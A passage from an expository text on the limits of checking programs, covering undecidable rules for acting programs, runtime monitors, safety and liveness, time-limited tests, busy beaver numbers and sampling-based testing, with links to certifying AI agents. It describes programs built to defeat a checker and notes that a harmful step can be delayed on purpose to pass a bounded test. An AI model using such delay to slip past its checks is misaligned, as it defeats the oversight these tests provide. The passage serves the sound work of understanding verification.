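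The last two rules are also harder to decide than the first. Pérez-Acle shows that an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program halts, would let the gatekeeper decide the first rule but not the other two. Those need a stronger oracle that solves the halting problem for programs that can consult the first oracle. The difference also appears among small programs of one to four instructions, where the cautious methods certified 98.2% for the first rule but only 42.6% for the second, leaving out programs whose status was unresolved.

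Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require something the program visibly does, such as calling an audit routine on input 0 or publishing a signed statement before acting. The rule "calls the audit routine before writing any file" is confirmable if it requires the call to happen. If it only forbids writing a file before the call, a program that does nothing complies, and the rule is a prohibition like the first one. A rule requiring the call on every input would not be confirmable either.

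### Safety, liveness and monitoring

Engineers face the same limits when they watch a single system meant to run for ever, such as a lift controller. In runtime verification, also called monitoring, a separate program, the monitor, observes the system step by step and outputs "true", "false" or "?". Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification* that the method is useful for black-box systems, which have no reliable model. A monitor outputs "true" only if every possible continuation of what it has observed satisfies the requirement, and "false" only if none does, so both verdicts are permanent.

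A safety property requires that something bad never happens. This means that any violation occurs after finitely many steps, and no continuation can repair it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. This means that every finite record has some continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite record can refute it. The negation of a safety property is a guarantee or co-safety property, which a finite record confirms whenever it holds. "The lift eventually reaches the top floor" is both a liveness and a guarantee property.

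Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property of runs is a safety property combined with a liveness property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a new, computer-checked proof. Suppose a door must not open before a guard gives a signal, and the signal must eventually come. The first condition is the safety part and the second is the liveness part. In general, the safety part of a requirement P allows every run that no finite record shows to violate P. The liveness part allows the runs that satisfy P and those that violate the safety part, so only the runs that satisfy P meet both. The second part is a liveness property because every finite record has a continuation that it allows. Either some continuation satisfies P, or the record has already broken the safety part and every continuation is allowed.

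Some requirements give a monitor nothing to do. Amjad and colleagues discuss "every request is eventually acknowledged". Whatever has happened so far, the system could go on to receive requests for ever without acknowledging any, which violates the requirement. It could also go on to acknowledge everything, which satisfies it. A monitor would output "?" for ever. Here are some other requirements, adapted from an exercise in Bollig's notes:

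| Requirement on a run | Violations always show | Fulfilment always shows | A verdict always stays possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light is always on | Yes | No | Yes |
| The light is on at some time | No | Yes | Yes |
| The light is on at the second step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The light is on at some time, or the motor always runs | No | No | Yes |
| The light is on again and again, without end | No | No | No |
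| The light is on at the second step, or again and again without end | No | No | No |

The last column uses Bollig's definition, under which a property is monitorable if, whatever the monitor has observed, some continuation still leads to "true" or "false". Researchers disagree about the definition. According to *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023), an early one admitted only safety properties whose violations a procedure can list. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) treats monitorability as a matter of degree and suggests, as a minimum, that a monitor reach a verdict on some finite run. The last requirement in the table meets this minimum but not Bollig's definition, because the monitor outputs "true" if the light is on at the second step but never reaches a verdict if it is off.

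Some safety properties fail the condition that a procedure can list their violations. One example is the rule "never print the text of a program that runs for ever". It is a safety property because printing a forbidden text cannot be undone. But no monitor can recognise every violation, since it would have to confirm that the printed program never halts. Pérez-Acle's theorem likewise requires a list of patterns that a procedure can produce.

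A monitor observes one run, while the three rules cover a program's behaviour on one or more inputs. A monitor can confirm that a program has answered one particular request, but showing that the program complies with the third rule would take infinitely many such confirmations. The rule about secrets compares two runs, so it is not a property of a single run. Bollig calls such requirements hyperproperties.

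The table assumes that the system could do anything next. A monitor can reach more verdicts if its designer knows what the system can do. In one of Bollig's examples, adapted here to a machine with lights, the machine shows white for some time, then either green or red once, and then white for ever. A monitor for "never shows red" could not normally output "true", but if its designer knows how this machine works, it can do so as soon as green appears. But even with a perfect model of the system, no monitor can detect a fault that changes nothing visible.

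### Reading compared with running

In Bollig's example, the designer of the monitor already knows what kind of system it is. How much can a single procedure extract from the code of an arbitrary program? Hoyrup and Rojas collect the classical answers:

| | Deciding a property | Confirming a property |
|---|---|---|
| Partial functions | Reading and running are equal (Rice) | Reading and running are equal (Rice–Shapiro) |
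| Total functions | Reading and running are equal (Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield and Tseitin) | Reading is stronger (Friedberg) |

Someone who reads the code can also run it, so they can prove at least as much as someone who can only run it. In the second row, the procedure only has to be right about programs that answer every input, and someone else has to guarantee that the program being tested is one of them. With this guarantee, some properties that were only confirmable become decidable. For example, a tester can decide whether such a program returns 16 on input 4 by running it on 4 and waiting for the answer, which is certain to come.

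Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1957 that access to the code doesn't help a procedure decide a property of total functions. *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021) credits Grigori Tseitin with an independent and more general proof in 1962. It counts the theorem among the most important in computable analysis, the study of computing with infinite objects such as real numbers.

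To see why the theorem holds, suppose that D decides a property P correctly for every program that always answers, and let f be a total function with P. We write a program t that can obtain its own text and that copies f until D approves t:

```
t(n):
    run D on t for n steps
    if D has not output "yes" by then: return f(n)
    else: find a total function g that lacks P and
          agrees with f on every input copied so far
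          return g(n)
```

If D never output "yes" for t, then t would copy f on every input and have P, so D would be wrong. D must therefore output "yes" after some number of steps, s. By then t has copied f on the inputs below s. If t could find a suitable g, it would behave like g and lack P, so D would again be wrong. Therefore no suitable g exists, and every total function that agrees with f on the inputs below s has P, so the first s outputs of f are enough to prove that f has P.

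The proof still needs a list of functions for the program t to search. The functions that return 0 from some point on are enough, because a similar argument shows that if any total function would serve as g, one of these would too. The proof also needs a way for the tester to tell when enough outputs have come in. Applying the construction to every program in place of f gives a list of opening runs of outputs that settle whether a function has P, and the tester waits until the outputs match one of them. The same method works for functions that lack P.

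Even if a program is guaranteed to always answer, no general procedure can decide whether all its answers are even numbers. The next answer could be odd, however many even ones the program has already given.

### Friedberg's example

In 1958 Richard Friedberg found a property of total functions that a procedure can confirm from the code but not by running the program. Hoyrup and Rojas present it in terms of compressible numbers. A number n is compressible if some program shorter than log₂ n bits prints it. Since log₂ n is roughly the length of n in binary, a compressible number has a description shorter than its binary form. For example, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 1,001 binary digits to write out, but a short program can compute it. Infinitely many numbers are not compressible. There are 2ᵏ numbers below 2ᵏ, counting 0, but fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so for every k at least one of those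 numbers has no program that short.

A total function has Friedberg's property if it returns 0 on every input, or if the first input with a nonzero output is compressible.

Suppose a tester knows nothing about a program's code and sees it return 0 on every input tried. The function that always returns 0 has the property, so a tester who can confirm the property must output "yes" for it at some point, perhaps after a million zeros. But another function also returns 0 on all those inputs and first returns 1 on a later input that is not compressible. The tester would output "yes" for this function too, and would be wrong. Waiting for a billion zeros does not help, because there are always larger numbers that are not compressible.

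Now suppose the tester has the program's code, which is 20 bits long. If the program's first non-zero output comes on input n, we can describe n by saying "run this program on 0, 1, 2, … and print the first input with a non-zero output". This description takes 20 bits for the program and a fixed number of bits, c, for the instruction. If n is greater than 2²⁰⁺ᶜ, the description is shorter than log₂ n bits, so n is compressible.

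The tester therefore runs the program on every input up to 2²⁰⁺ᶜ. If all the outputs are 0, the answer is "yes", because either the program always returns 0 or its first non-zero output comes later, on a compressible input. If the first non-zero output appears within this range, on some input n, the tester runs all programs shorter than log₂ n bits in rotation and outputs "yes" if one of them prints n. Ignoring the constant c, about 2²⁰ outputs (roughly a million) are enough, but only because the tester knows the program's length; without it, no number of outputs would be enough.

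The procedure can confirm the property but does not decide it, because the search for a short program may never end if the first non-zero output comes on an incompressible input.

### Why the length is all that helps

The tester in this example used nothing from the code except its length. Someone without the code could do the same if they knew that *some* program of at most 20 bits computes the function. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that this holds in general. Let K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f, be the length of the shortest program that computes f. A procedure can confirm a property of total functions from the code if and only if a tester who is given any upper bound on K(f) can confirm it by running the program. The bound can be far above K(f), but the tester may then have to check more outputs.

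The proof is simplest for a restricted programming language in which every program halts, the case treated in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*. Suppose a tester can run f and is given a number k such that some program of at most k bits computes f. There are only finitely many programs that short. The tester runs them all and crosses out each one that gives a different output from f. Meanwhile, it applies the confirmer to each program's code and ticks those that get a "yes". When every program has a tick or a cross, the tester outputs "yes" for f. This answer is correct because the program that computes f never gets a cross, so it must have a tick. If f has the property, the tester will eventually output "yes", because every program on the list that computes f eventually gets a tick and every other program eventually gets a cross.

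In an ordinary language this can fail, because a program on the list may run for ever on some input and never get either mark. Hoyrup and Rojas get round this by combining any program a with each program b on the list to make a hybrid. The hybrid copies a until the confirmer outputs "yes" for the hybrid itself, and then switches to b. Once the confirmer has output "yes" for all the hybrids, they have used only a finite part of a's outputs. If f begins with that part, then f has the property, because some b on the list computes f, the hybrid made from that b also computes f, and the confirmer has already output "yes" for that hybrid. The tester tries every a in rotation. If f has the property, the search succeeds at the latest when a is a program for f.

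However, Hoyrup and Rojas show that no procedure can always work out a program for f from its outputs and a bound on K(f), since this would solve the halting problem. For endless sequences of 0s and 1s, a procedure can make a series of guesses that settles on a correct program, but it can never determine that it has reached the last guess. By the theorem, a confirmer that has the outputs and the bound gains nothing from also having the code.

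In some cases we know exactly which properties we can prove only with the code. One case is machines that either print zeros for ever or print some number of zeros and then a one. Hoyrup and Rojas show that, for these machines, all such properties are built from variants of Friedberg's property that replace log₂ n with another computable bound that grows without limit.

In the restricted languages, reading the code is more powerful than running the program even for *deciding* a property. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* numbers all the programs of such a language and considers the property that, for every n, some program with a number of at most h(n) reproduces the function's first n outputs. Here h is a computable bound that never decreases and grows without limit. Program number 500, for example, reproduces all its own outputs, so the condition holds once h(n) reaches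 500. A procedure can check the finitely many remaining values of n. Someone who can only run the program cannot even confirm the property, because the next output might be one that no program with a low enough number produces.

The code of partial functions can also help if the procedure may revise its answer. In 1984, Victor Selivanov found a property for which a reader of the code can start with "no", change to "yes" and later return to "no", ending with the right verdict. A tester who can only run the program cannot do this. Hoyrup and Rojas show that the advantage again comes entirely from the bound on length, and that this holds for any fixed number of changes.

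### Exceptions

Hoyrup and Rojas found two kinds of task for which the code of a partial function gives more than a bound on its length. One arises when both the reader and the tester have an oracle for the halting problem. Take a program without input that either halts or runs forever. The reader can submit its code to the oracle and learn at once whether it will halt. The tester has no code to submit and can't conclude from any length of silence that the program will never halt, because in this model an answer may reach the tester after any delay. A bound on length doesn't help either, since both kinds of behaviour have very short programs. For total functions, the theorem holds whatever oracle the two share. Hoyrup and Rojas prove this separately for oracles that solve the halting problem and for those that don't, and they show that no single method works for all oracles.

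The other kind of task asks for an infinite object instead of a yes or a number, such as turning a given program into a procedure that confirms some property of total functions. For some tasks of this kind, the code of a partial function is more useful than a bound on the code's length, which is more useful than just running the program. Hoyrup and Rojas leave open whether the code of a total function can ever be more useful than the bound.

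### What the theorems ignore

None of these theorems limits running time, so a procedure that finishes after a trillion years counts the same as one that finishes in a second. In Friedberg's example, the constant c depends on the programming language. If the instruction takes 30 bits, the tester of the 20-bit program has to check about 2⁵⁰ outputs instead of 2²⁰, which takes 13 days at a billion outputs a second. For a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, checking 2¹⁰⁰ outputs would take 40 trillion years at that speed, even without counting c. Knowing the length therefore helps in theory, but nobody could use it this way for programs of ordinary size.

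Entries marked "equal" in the table mean that reading a program's code and running it can eventually settle the same questions, though one can take longer than the other, as the circuit with a stored password shows. These entries also cover only procedures that must work for every program. Reading the code of one particular program, such as `return 2 * n`, can still settle questions that no number of test runs could.

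## Replacing an endless question with a time limit

Any question about what a program does in its first T steps on a given input is decidable, because a tester can run it for T steps and check. Limits like this make all three rules for programs that act decidable. Checking the ban on a forbidden action takes one run of T steps, and checking the rule about secrets takes two, one for each memo. The rule that a program must answer every request also needs a limit on the number of requests, and checking it takes one run per request.

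A test that runs for T steps does not show what the program does at step T + 1. In the small programming language that Pérez-Acle uses for simulations, a program can count down from d and then open the safe at step 2d + 3. A program that counts down from a million therefore passes a test of two million steps. How useful a time limit is depends on how much computation a long test takes and how often a short one gives a misleading result.

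### The cost of always being right

A checker that reads the code can often reach a verdict in far fewer than T steps. A program that counts to a trillion and returns 0 is plainly harmless. But a proof that Pérez-Acle published in November 2026, in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that a checker that is always right must spend about T steps on some program. The proof adds a clock to the `contrary` trick. Given any checker, we write:

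```
d():
    run the checker on the text of d, with limit T
    if it returns "safe": open the safe
    if it returns "unsafe": stop
```

Suppose the checker takes t steps to judge d, and d needs c steps of its own to imitate each of them. If c · t is comfortably less than T, d has the verdict before the limit and makes it false. The checker can be right only if its verdict comes too late for d to act on, so t must be at least about T/c. For a limit of a million steps and c = 10, that is about 100,000 steps. The general form of the bound is

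c · g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀,

where ℓ is the length of the checker's input, c₀ is the few steps d needs to act, and g allows for machines on which imitation is slower.

The program d is short because it contains T only as a number, and a trillion takes only 40 bits to write. A short program can therefore force a very long check. The argument adapts the time-hierarchy theorem, a standard result that machines can solve more problems given more time.

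An engineer can also run the program in a sandbox, a sealed environment that blocks the forbidden action. This takes about T steps. In the worst case, a code check that is always right can be at most a constant factor faster, but it can be much faster on average. For instance, it can first look for an easy argument that settles the question and run the program only if it finds none.

Pérez-Acle tried the construction on eight checkers, with limits T from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker ran the program for the full T steps and was right every time. Another ran it for T/2 steps and approved it, but the program opened the safe at step T/2 + 3. The other six were also wrong at every limit. They included one that ran the program for √T steps and one that searched its text for the forbidden instruction.

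### Machines with finite memory

For a machine with m bits of memory, a limit of 2ᵐ steps answers the endless question exactly, because a machine still running after that many steps has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. For one kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, that limit is a number with 2,467 digits. Many machines repeat a configuration much earlier, and the answer is often clear from the code, but no checker can rely on either. If we set T = 2ᵐ in the proof above, the text of d is only about m bits long, but a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps to judge it.

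### How often a short test misses a violation

Programs like d exist only because someone wrote them to defeat a checker. To see how often other programs mislead a short test, Pérez-Acle drew 200,000 random programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all, with every sequence of instructions equally likely. The programs had three registers (memory cells for whole numbers) and could load constants from 0 to 7. Pérez-Acle labelled a program safe or unsafe only on conclusive evidence, such as a repeated configuration, and excluded the programs that no method could settle.

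Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none. Shorter programs acted sooner, so an 8-step test caught every unsafe program of four instructions.

The 30.2% is a share of a small group. Of all programs with 24 instructions, safe and unsafe, the 8-step test misjudged only about one in 200. But a checker that approved every program would have misjudged only one in 60.

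The steep fall in misses is partly due to how Pérez-Acle sampled the programs. A plain countdown from 7, the largest constant available, delays the forbidden action only to step 17. With constants up to a million, the same few instructions could delay it for two million steps. Some of the excluded programs may also take the forbidden action very late, in which case the miss rates are slightly too low.

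Real programs differ from random ones because people write them for a purpose, such as working through long files or waiting for a date. Someone who wants to get past a test can also delay the harmful step on purpose. Pérez-Acle warns that the figures are not estimates of how deployed AI agents behave, and that another way of drawing programs would give other rates. The simulations do show that a late violation requires some structure, which random instructions rarely have. Ordinary software has plenty of structure, so a limit of 128 steps would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

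The simple program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture passed the test at every limit Pérez-Acle tried, from 10 steps to a million. By the end of the longest run, it had examined every even number up to 2,000,004. A similar program, which tests the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001. The test can detect a false conjecture if a counterexample appears before the limit, but it cannot distinguish a true conjecture from one whose first counterexample comes later.

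### An error that longer runs do not remove

For the rule about secrets, the test compares what a program has published after T steps for each of the two memos. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, tests of 128 steps or more approved no program that leaks, but they still rejected some programs that comply. The share of compliant programs rejected did not fall as the limit rose from 64 steps to 4,096, the highest tried. It ranged from 0.03% for the shortest programs to 0.37% for the longest.

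The test rejected 5,434 compliant programs at 4,096 steps because each publishes the same endless sequence for both memos, but at different speeds. Suppose a program publishes a 0 every two steps for one memo and every three steps for the other. After 600 steps the reports contain 300 and 200 zeros, and after 6,000 steps they contain 3,000 and 2,000. The reports differ at every limit above three steps, although the complete reports are identical.

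A tester could instead compare the reports only as far as the shorter one goes. This would clear all these programs. But whatever the time limit, it would also clear a program that leaks by publishing a 0 for one memo and nothing for the other.

### Do most programs stop quickly or never?

Two theoretical results seem to show that a time limit works for typical programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that a fast procedure decides halting for almost all Turing machines, meaning that the share of n-state machines it can decide approaches 100% as n grows. The procedure runs an n-state machine for at most n steps and gives a verdict if the machine halts, or its head runs off the end of the tape, before any state repeats.

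In this model the tape has a left end, and the head starts there. When a machine enters a state for the first time, the rule for that state has not yet affected the run, so half of all machines with the same history move left next and half move right. The head therefore follows a random walk as long as the states are new, and a large random machine has so many states that it rarely repeats one early. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually steps off the left end with probability 1. Half of the walks do so at the first step and about 92% within 100 steps. The procedure's answer is therefore usually "does not halt", most often because the machine has crashed by stepping off the tape.

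This result depends on the machine model, as Hamkins and Miasnikov themselves point out. Their proof fails for a tape that is endless in both directions, which is an equally common model, and they call the situation "unsatisfactory". Even on the one-ended tape, almost all machines would halt if running off the end counted as halting. For every model, they can prove only the much weaker result that about 13.5% (1/e²) of large machines have no rule that leads to the halt state, so checking the rules is enough to show that these machines never halt. They also note that if texts with syntax errors count as C++ programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program is trivial.

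*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) defines this kind of partial success in general terms. A set is almost decidable if a procedure can decide it within some decidable region whose share of all cases approaches 100%. The guarantee is weak because the share depends on how one numbers the cases. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that one can recode any problem, without making it easier, so that the cases that matter make up a share that approaches zero.

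In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay ask how likely it is that an N-bit program that is still running will halt later. They assume a computable probability distribution over running times. For any k, they can then compute a time limit T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution. Every distribution over the whole numbers gives very large numbers a small total probability, so halting at a very large time is improbable by assumption. In the worked example, the probability falls below one in a million once T exceeds 20 plus a constant that depends only on the machine. This threshold is the same for programs of any length, even though anyone can write a program that counts to a billion and then halts.

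Their second argument does not need this assumption. Given a program p of N bits, a slightly longer program can run p, count its steps and print the total. So if p halts, its stopping time can be described in little more than N bits. Most numbers above about 2²ᴺ have no description that short, so a program that has run for that long can stop only at one of the rare times that have one. But this does not make the program unlikely to stop. There are only 2ᴺ programs of N bits, and each stops at most once, so their stopping times must be rare among large numbers even if every program halts.

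Calude and Stay warn that the result means something only for an "honest" universal machine, because someone could design one on which a one-bit program tests a famous conjecture, making the threshold absurdly small. They also warn that the threshold grows exponentially with the program's length. On one natural machine, the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture has 3,484 bits, so the limit would be at least 2⁶⁹⁶⁸ steps.

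### The longest finite run

There are finitely many N-bit programs, so there is a longest time that any of them runs before halting. A program still running after that time will never halt, so a tester who knew the limit could determine whether a given N-bit program halts by running it for that long. No procedure can compute the limit for every N, but people have found it for very small machines.

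Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962 as the busy beaver game. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, can take from a blank tape before halting. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, prove that S(5) = 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the machine that runs for this long in 1989. It starts in state A on a tape full of zeros, and these are all its rules:

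| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, enter B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, enter D |
| E | halt | write 0, go left, enter A |

Because the value of S(5) is known, a tester can prove whether a five-state machine halts by running it for a limited number of steps. Suppose the machine is sealed, and the tester knows only that it has five states and two symbols and starts on a blank tape. If it is still running after 47,176,870 steps, it will never halt. A computer can simulate that many steps in a fraction of a second. As with Friedberg's property, the tester needs to know the machine's size but not its rules.

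Finding the limit still required analysing code. Running the machines could show that one of them halts after 47,176,870 steps, but someone had to prove that each machine still running after that would never halt.

There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues reduces them to 181,385,789 by starting with a machine that has no rules, running it until it reaches a step that requires one, and creating a branch for each possible rule. This avoids listing machines that differ only in rules they never use, and the proof also skips those that differ only in the names of their states. Programs called deciders then try to determine whether each remaining machine halts. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting ones, and is impossible for the machine to leave. For example, if a machine only moves right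 and writes ones, every configuration it reaches has a block of ones to the left of the head and blank tape ahead. If no such configuration halts, the machine runs for ever.

None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many for any computer to simulate one by one. Xu (2024) analysed another in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* by describing the tape as a list of whole numbers and working out how the list changes. The proof assistant Coq has now checked every step of the whole argument, including the enumeration of the machines.

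For larger machines, the time limit is hard to find because knowing it would settle famous problems. A 25-state machine halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so proving the value of S(25) requires settling the conjecture. A 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news page, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude have proved the hypothesis, and that a computer has checked the proof. So this machine never halts, which running it could not have established. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs for ever, and so it cannot prove the value of S(748).

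### Six states

S(6) is still unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a contributor called mxdys set the record in June 2025 by finding a machine that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. This number is the value of the last of three towers of tens, in which each ten is the exponent of the one below. The first tower has eight tens, the second has as many tens as the first one's value, and the third has as many as the second one's value. A tester could never watch such a run to the end, so people prove that these machines halt by finding rules that cover huge numbers of steps at once.

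Blanchard and colleagues counted about 1,214 undecided machines in 2025, out of some 33 billion. The best known, Antihydra, follows a rule that replaces an even x by 3x/2 and an odd x by (3x − 1)/2. Starting from 8, this gives 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

If odd and even numbers come up like heads and tails, the two counts stay nearly equal in proportion and the machine almost certainly never halts. From the part of the sequence already computed, Blanchard and colleagues estimate that its chance of halting is below one in 10^224,394,394. The estimate is not a proof, because nobody has shown that the sequence behaves like coin tosses. They note that poor models of this kind can give a probability of 1 that a machine will halt even when mathematicians have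 proved that it won't.

*At the Limits of Computability* (2026) still lists open cases with six states. In October, Darth Sahara's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) reported on a system that Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built around the AI model Gemini. The system found rules for 11 six-state machines that had no published analysis, and proved them in the proof checker Lean. The rules cover many steps at a time, but no one yet knows whether any of the 11 machines halts.

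Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), and they place this in a tradition of similar predictions. In 1963 Radó called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless", and in 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five.

### Verdicts that settle without notice

From 1989 onwards, the best available guess for S(5) was 47,176,870. It was correct, but nobody could rule out a longer halting run until 2024. The same happens for every n if we run all n-state machines in parallel and keep reporting the length of the longest run that has ended so far. The reported number eventually reaches S(n) and never changes again, but we can't tell from the procedure when this has happened.

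A tester who keeps raising the time limit is following a kind of procedure that Hilary Putnam described in 1965. The tester may revise the verdict any finite number of times, and only the last verdict has to be right. Halting is decidable in this sense, because the tester can answer "runs for ever" until the program halts and then change the answer to "halts", which takes at most one revision. The same method works for testing whether a program ever takes a forbidden action.

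E. Mark Gold applied the idea to learning in 1967. Suppose a learner sees a function's outputs one by one and has to guess a program for it. If the function has a program in a language whose programs all halt, the learner can list all the programs in that language and always guess the first one that fits the outputs so far. Each wrong program eventually gives a wrong output, so the guess settles on a correct one. Gold also proved that no learner can do this for every total function that has a program.

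The other two rules for programs that act are out of reach even for verdicts that may change. Suppose a procedure R gives an endless series of verdicts on whether a program answers every request, and always settles on the right one. Then we can write:

```
t(n):
    run R on the text of t
    wait for a "no" that comes after the first n verdicts
    return 0
```

If R settles on "yes", it outputs "no" only finitely many times, so t leaves every request after some point unanswered and R is wrong. If R settles on "no", t eventually answers every request, so R is wrong in this case too.

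*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* extends this to the rule about secrets by building a new program from any program p. If the new program receives the first memo, it publishes zeros for ever. If it receives the second, it runs p on requests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and publishes a zero each time p answers. The two reports are the same exactly when p answers every request, so a procedure that settled on the right verdict about secrets would also do so about requests. When p answers every request, the new program publishes the same endless sequence at two speeds, as the programs in the simulation did. Some other way of comparing the reports could judge those particular programs correctly, but no procedure that keeps raising the time limit ends up right about every program.

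## Estimating a property from a sample of tests

A time limit makes every test end, but most programs have far too many possible inputs to test them all. A tester can instead run the program on a random sample of inputs and estimate the share of all inputs on which it fails. The number of tests needed depends on how small a share the tester wants to detect and how sure the tester wants to be. It does not depend on how long the program is or how many inputs it accepts.

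### What a clean series of tests shows

Let the failure rate p be the probability that a program fails on a random input from the test distribution. It equals 1 − μ, where μ is the reliability that Ray and Thakkar define. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If we rule out every failure rate that would produce N passes less than 5% of the time, we are left with

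p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

This bound is very nearly 3/N, because (1 − p)ᴺ is close to e^(−pN) when p is small, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. After 300 tests without a failure, the exact bound is 0.994% and the approximation gives 1%. After 3,000, the figures are 0.0998% and 0.1%. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3, which gives the earlier bound for Netflix's 86.4 billion requests.

The 95% confidence level means that, whatever a program's true failure rate is, the method has at most a 5% chance of producing a bound below it. The probability that a particular program's rate is below 3/N may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely a low rate was before the tests.

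If some tests fail, the share that fail estimates p. Hoeffding's inequality puts the error below √(1.84/N) with 95% confidence. For 10,000 tests, this gives the 1.4 percentage points mentioned earlier for the share of everyday inputs that a program answers. Halving this error bound takes four times as many tests, compared with twice as many for the bound from a series with no failures.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual tests is valid only if the tests are independent. Suppose a tester runs 300 inputs ten times each, for 3,000 tests in total. If the program is deterministic, the repeats add no information and the bound is still 1%. Tests can also depend on each other through the program's memory. A program that crashes after 5,000 requests because it never frees memory will pass any number of tests if the tester restarts it before each one.

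Once someone changes the program, even to repair it, the earlier tests concern a different program and the count of tests starts again at zero. Testing one version after another until one passes also weakens the result. If a team submits 20 bad versions and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Why undecidability is no obstacle

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program. A sampling tester only estimates a share of inputs, within a margin of error, and is occasionally wrong. Even this would be impossible without the time limit. The earlier program t, which runs a on i and then returns 2 * n, answers either every input or none. If a procedure could estimate to within 40 percentage points the share of inputs that t eventually answers, and be right two times out of three, it could also determine whether a halts on i with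 the same reliability. Pérez-Acle's result about randomised procedures rules this out.

If each test is limited to T steps, its outcome is decidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes the same point about policies for AI agents. With this limit, the tester estimates the share of inputs on which the program shows a given behaviour within T steps, and no theorem rules out such an estimate.

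The tester has to decide in advance how to count runs that reach the time limit. Suppose 10,000 tests produce 9,700 right answers, 100 wrong ones and 200 timeouts. If a late answer is useless, as it is from a terrain warning system, timeouts are failures and the measured failure rate is 3%. If late answers are acceptable, the rate in the sample is between 1% and 3%, and the tester should report both figures. Leaving out the timeouts gives 100 failures in 9,800 tests, or about 1%, but this figure covers only the inputs on which the program finishes within the limit, which probably excludes the hard ones.

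When a test checks whether a machine takes a banned action, a run that times out without the action counts only as "no violation within T steps", where T is the time limit. A tester who sets the limit after seeing the results can therefore choose the measured failure rate, within some range.

### Property testing

So far the tester has judged each answer by itself. Some properties can only be detected by comparing several answers, and computer scientists have developed property testing for these. A property tester must distinguish functions that have a property from functions that are far from having it.

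Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998), in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, define property testing for any test distribution, extending an earlier definition by Ronitt Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan. The distance between two functions is the probability that they give different outputs on an input drawn from that distribution. For a chosen distance ε and error probability δ, the tester must, with probability at least 1 − δ, accept any function that has the property and reject any function at a distance of more than ε from all those that have it. If a function lacks the property but is within ε of one that has it, either verdict is allowed. Because of this allowance, property testing can need far fewer tests than deciding exactly whether a function has the property.

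The classic example is a test for linear functions by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. The functions take a string of n bits and return one bit. We add strings position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 110 + 011 = 101. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. Every such function looks at a fixed set of positions and returns 1 if the number of ones there is odd. Here is the test:

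```
repeat m times:
    choose strings x and y at random
    if f(x) + f(y) is not f(x + y):
        return "not linear"
return "linear, or close to it"
```

Each round picks two random strings, x and y, and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), with bits added modulo 2. A linear function always passes. The function that returns 1 only if the first two bits are both 1 can fail. It differs from the linear function that always returns 0 on a quarter of all strings, and no linear function is closer. If x starts with 10 and y starts with 01, f(x) and f(y) are both 0, but x + y starts with 11, so f(x + y) is 1 and the function fails. It fails a random round with probability 3/8, so it has less than a 1% chance of passing ten independent rounds.

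Dana Moshkovitz's 2016 lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare prove that a round rejects any function at distance ε from linear with probability at least 2ε/9. If a round rejects f with probability below 2/9, the proof constructs a linear function g from f. Each string y gives an estimate f(y) + f(x + y) of the value at x, and g(x) is the more common estimate. If f is linear, all these estimates equal f(x).

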